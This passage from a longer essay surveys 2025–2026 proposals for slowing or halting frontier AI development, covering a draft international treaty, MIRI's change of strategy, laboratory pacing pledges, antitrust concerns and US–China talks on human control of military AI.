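In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned these ideas into a draft treaty. It would limit how much computation developers can use to train a model, track AI chips, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

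The ban on research is there because controlling chips may not be enough. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a limit that was safe today would have to be 32 times lower in five years. Inspectors would then have to track far more machines, perhaps eventually including consumer hardware. Research on training across many scattered computers would make cheating easier still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the same team, therefore considers how to check that nobody is doing banned research, but leaves the choice of what to ban to the treaty's drafters.

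That seems harder than counting chips, because researchers can develop new ideas on a whiteboard, and harmless systems use much of the same mathematics. Governments might do better to focus on the relatively few experts at the frontier. After the Cold War, former Soviet scientists received incentives not to work on nuclear technology. But a state that wanted to cheat could pay its experts too, and monitoring them closely would restrict their freedom.

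Whoever controls an Off Switch could also abuse it. The team suggests a treaty with the same rules for every member, enforced by several countries, and thinks this is less likely to lead to authoritarian rule than letting one country dominate AI. It names the UN Security Council as one body that might be in charge, but the veto there blocked the Baruch Plan. A coalition without a veto could act more easily, but countries outside it might see its enforcement as an attack. An agreed halt could therefore still end in force, although the target would know the rules beforehand and could avoid an attack by following them.

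The largest obstacle is political. Barnett and Scher admit that too few people currently want a halt, so they ask governments only to keep the option open. Scher and colleagues admit the same about their treaty. The United States could pause first if its lead were long enough, as Lifland suggests, but if the lead were short, China would have to stop at the same time.

### MIRI's change of course

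In 2017, MIRI's plan relied on the first aligned AGI to end the period of acute risk. By 2025, its governance team was calling a similar plan reckless and dangerous. Under that plan, the American government would use an aligned superintelligence to "quash any competing AI projects".

The team has kept most of its older reasoning. It still wants a long, stable period in which people can work on alignment, and still thinks that somebody has to stop every dangerous project to get it. But it now wants a treaty to stop those projects, rather than the first AGI, and the treaty has to work before anyone builds AGI.

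MIRI shifted its effort towards policy and public communication from mid-2023, and announced the change early in 2024. Yudkowsky had already called for a moratorium in March 2023, although a year earlier he had expected coordination between the major powers only to delay disaster. The shift probably came more from pessimism about alignment than from optimism about politics. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a superintelligence which did what its American developers intended would be aligned "miraculously", and that solving alignment may take decades. A plan that needs an aligned AGI soon is useless to anyone who believes this, however unlikely a treaty may be. The paper gives the views of one team at MIRI, so it can't show that everyone there has given up on pivotal acts.

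### Slowing down by agreement and by law

By 2026 the heads of some leading laboratories were also asking for restraint, though much less of it. In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk also responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the laboratories, but pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration.

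Amodei's essay immediately revived the question of legitimacy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but didn't want the industry to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, the proposal could still benefit his company, since the leader gains if everyone keeps their current position.

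Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law, which exists to prevent cartels. The laboratories wanted an exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed as a ruse. In November, three lawyers offered the laboratories advice on working within the law, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). A law that set the same pace for everyone would largely avoid this problem, because companies can obey a law without making a deal with each other.

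Amodei asked for such a law in a second essay on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the law would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Companies would also have to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

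The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor is meant to keep AI research from speeding up beyond human control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic had also paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. It delayed its next training run, moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. But UA.News adds that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

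Altman and Greg Brockman answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits are closer than a waiting period to what MIRI's team wants, because they could stop progress instead of spacing it out. They would require a reliable way to measure a system's intelligence before it crosses the limit.

Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so the voluntary slowdown didn't include one of the three companies that matter most. The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a video start-up, who complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expected the large laboratories to write rules that only they could afford to follow. MIRI's team takes the danger of abuse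 by officials more seriously, though so far it has mostly posed research questions about how to prevent that abuse.

By contrast, Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes the proposals as too weak. Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly to show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies will copy them. Mowshowitz replied that competing also encourages those companies to race to superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

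Critch had expected demonstrations of surprising capabilities to win over outsiders, and by the end of 2026 they had won over some. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, after Meta's chief AI officer warned of losing control to it. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and Amodei was still asking Congress for a law at the end of November. Critch's sceptics could fairly say that some of the people with the most power to act remained unconvinced.

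### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most for a halt, began with something much smaller. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but they described what it would do in almost the same way (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

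On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements after the talks. More than a week later, neither government had explained how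 it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese state news agency did report that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI stayed under human control (cited in Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

Keeping a person in charge of a missile launch could prevent a terrible accident, but it doesn't slow the development of AGI. Bessent treated the two as separate matters and said the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and added, "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. If Chinese leaders believe that too, they have a strong reason to keep racing.

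The planned exchanges could still help with a later treaty. Inspectors from two countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both countries accept the same tests for those capabilities, and sharing test methods is a way to start. But a country can share its tests and still hide a data centre. By early December neither government had announced any limit on training or agreed to let the other inspect its chips.
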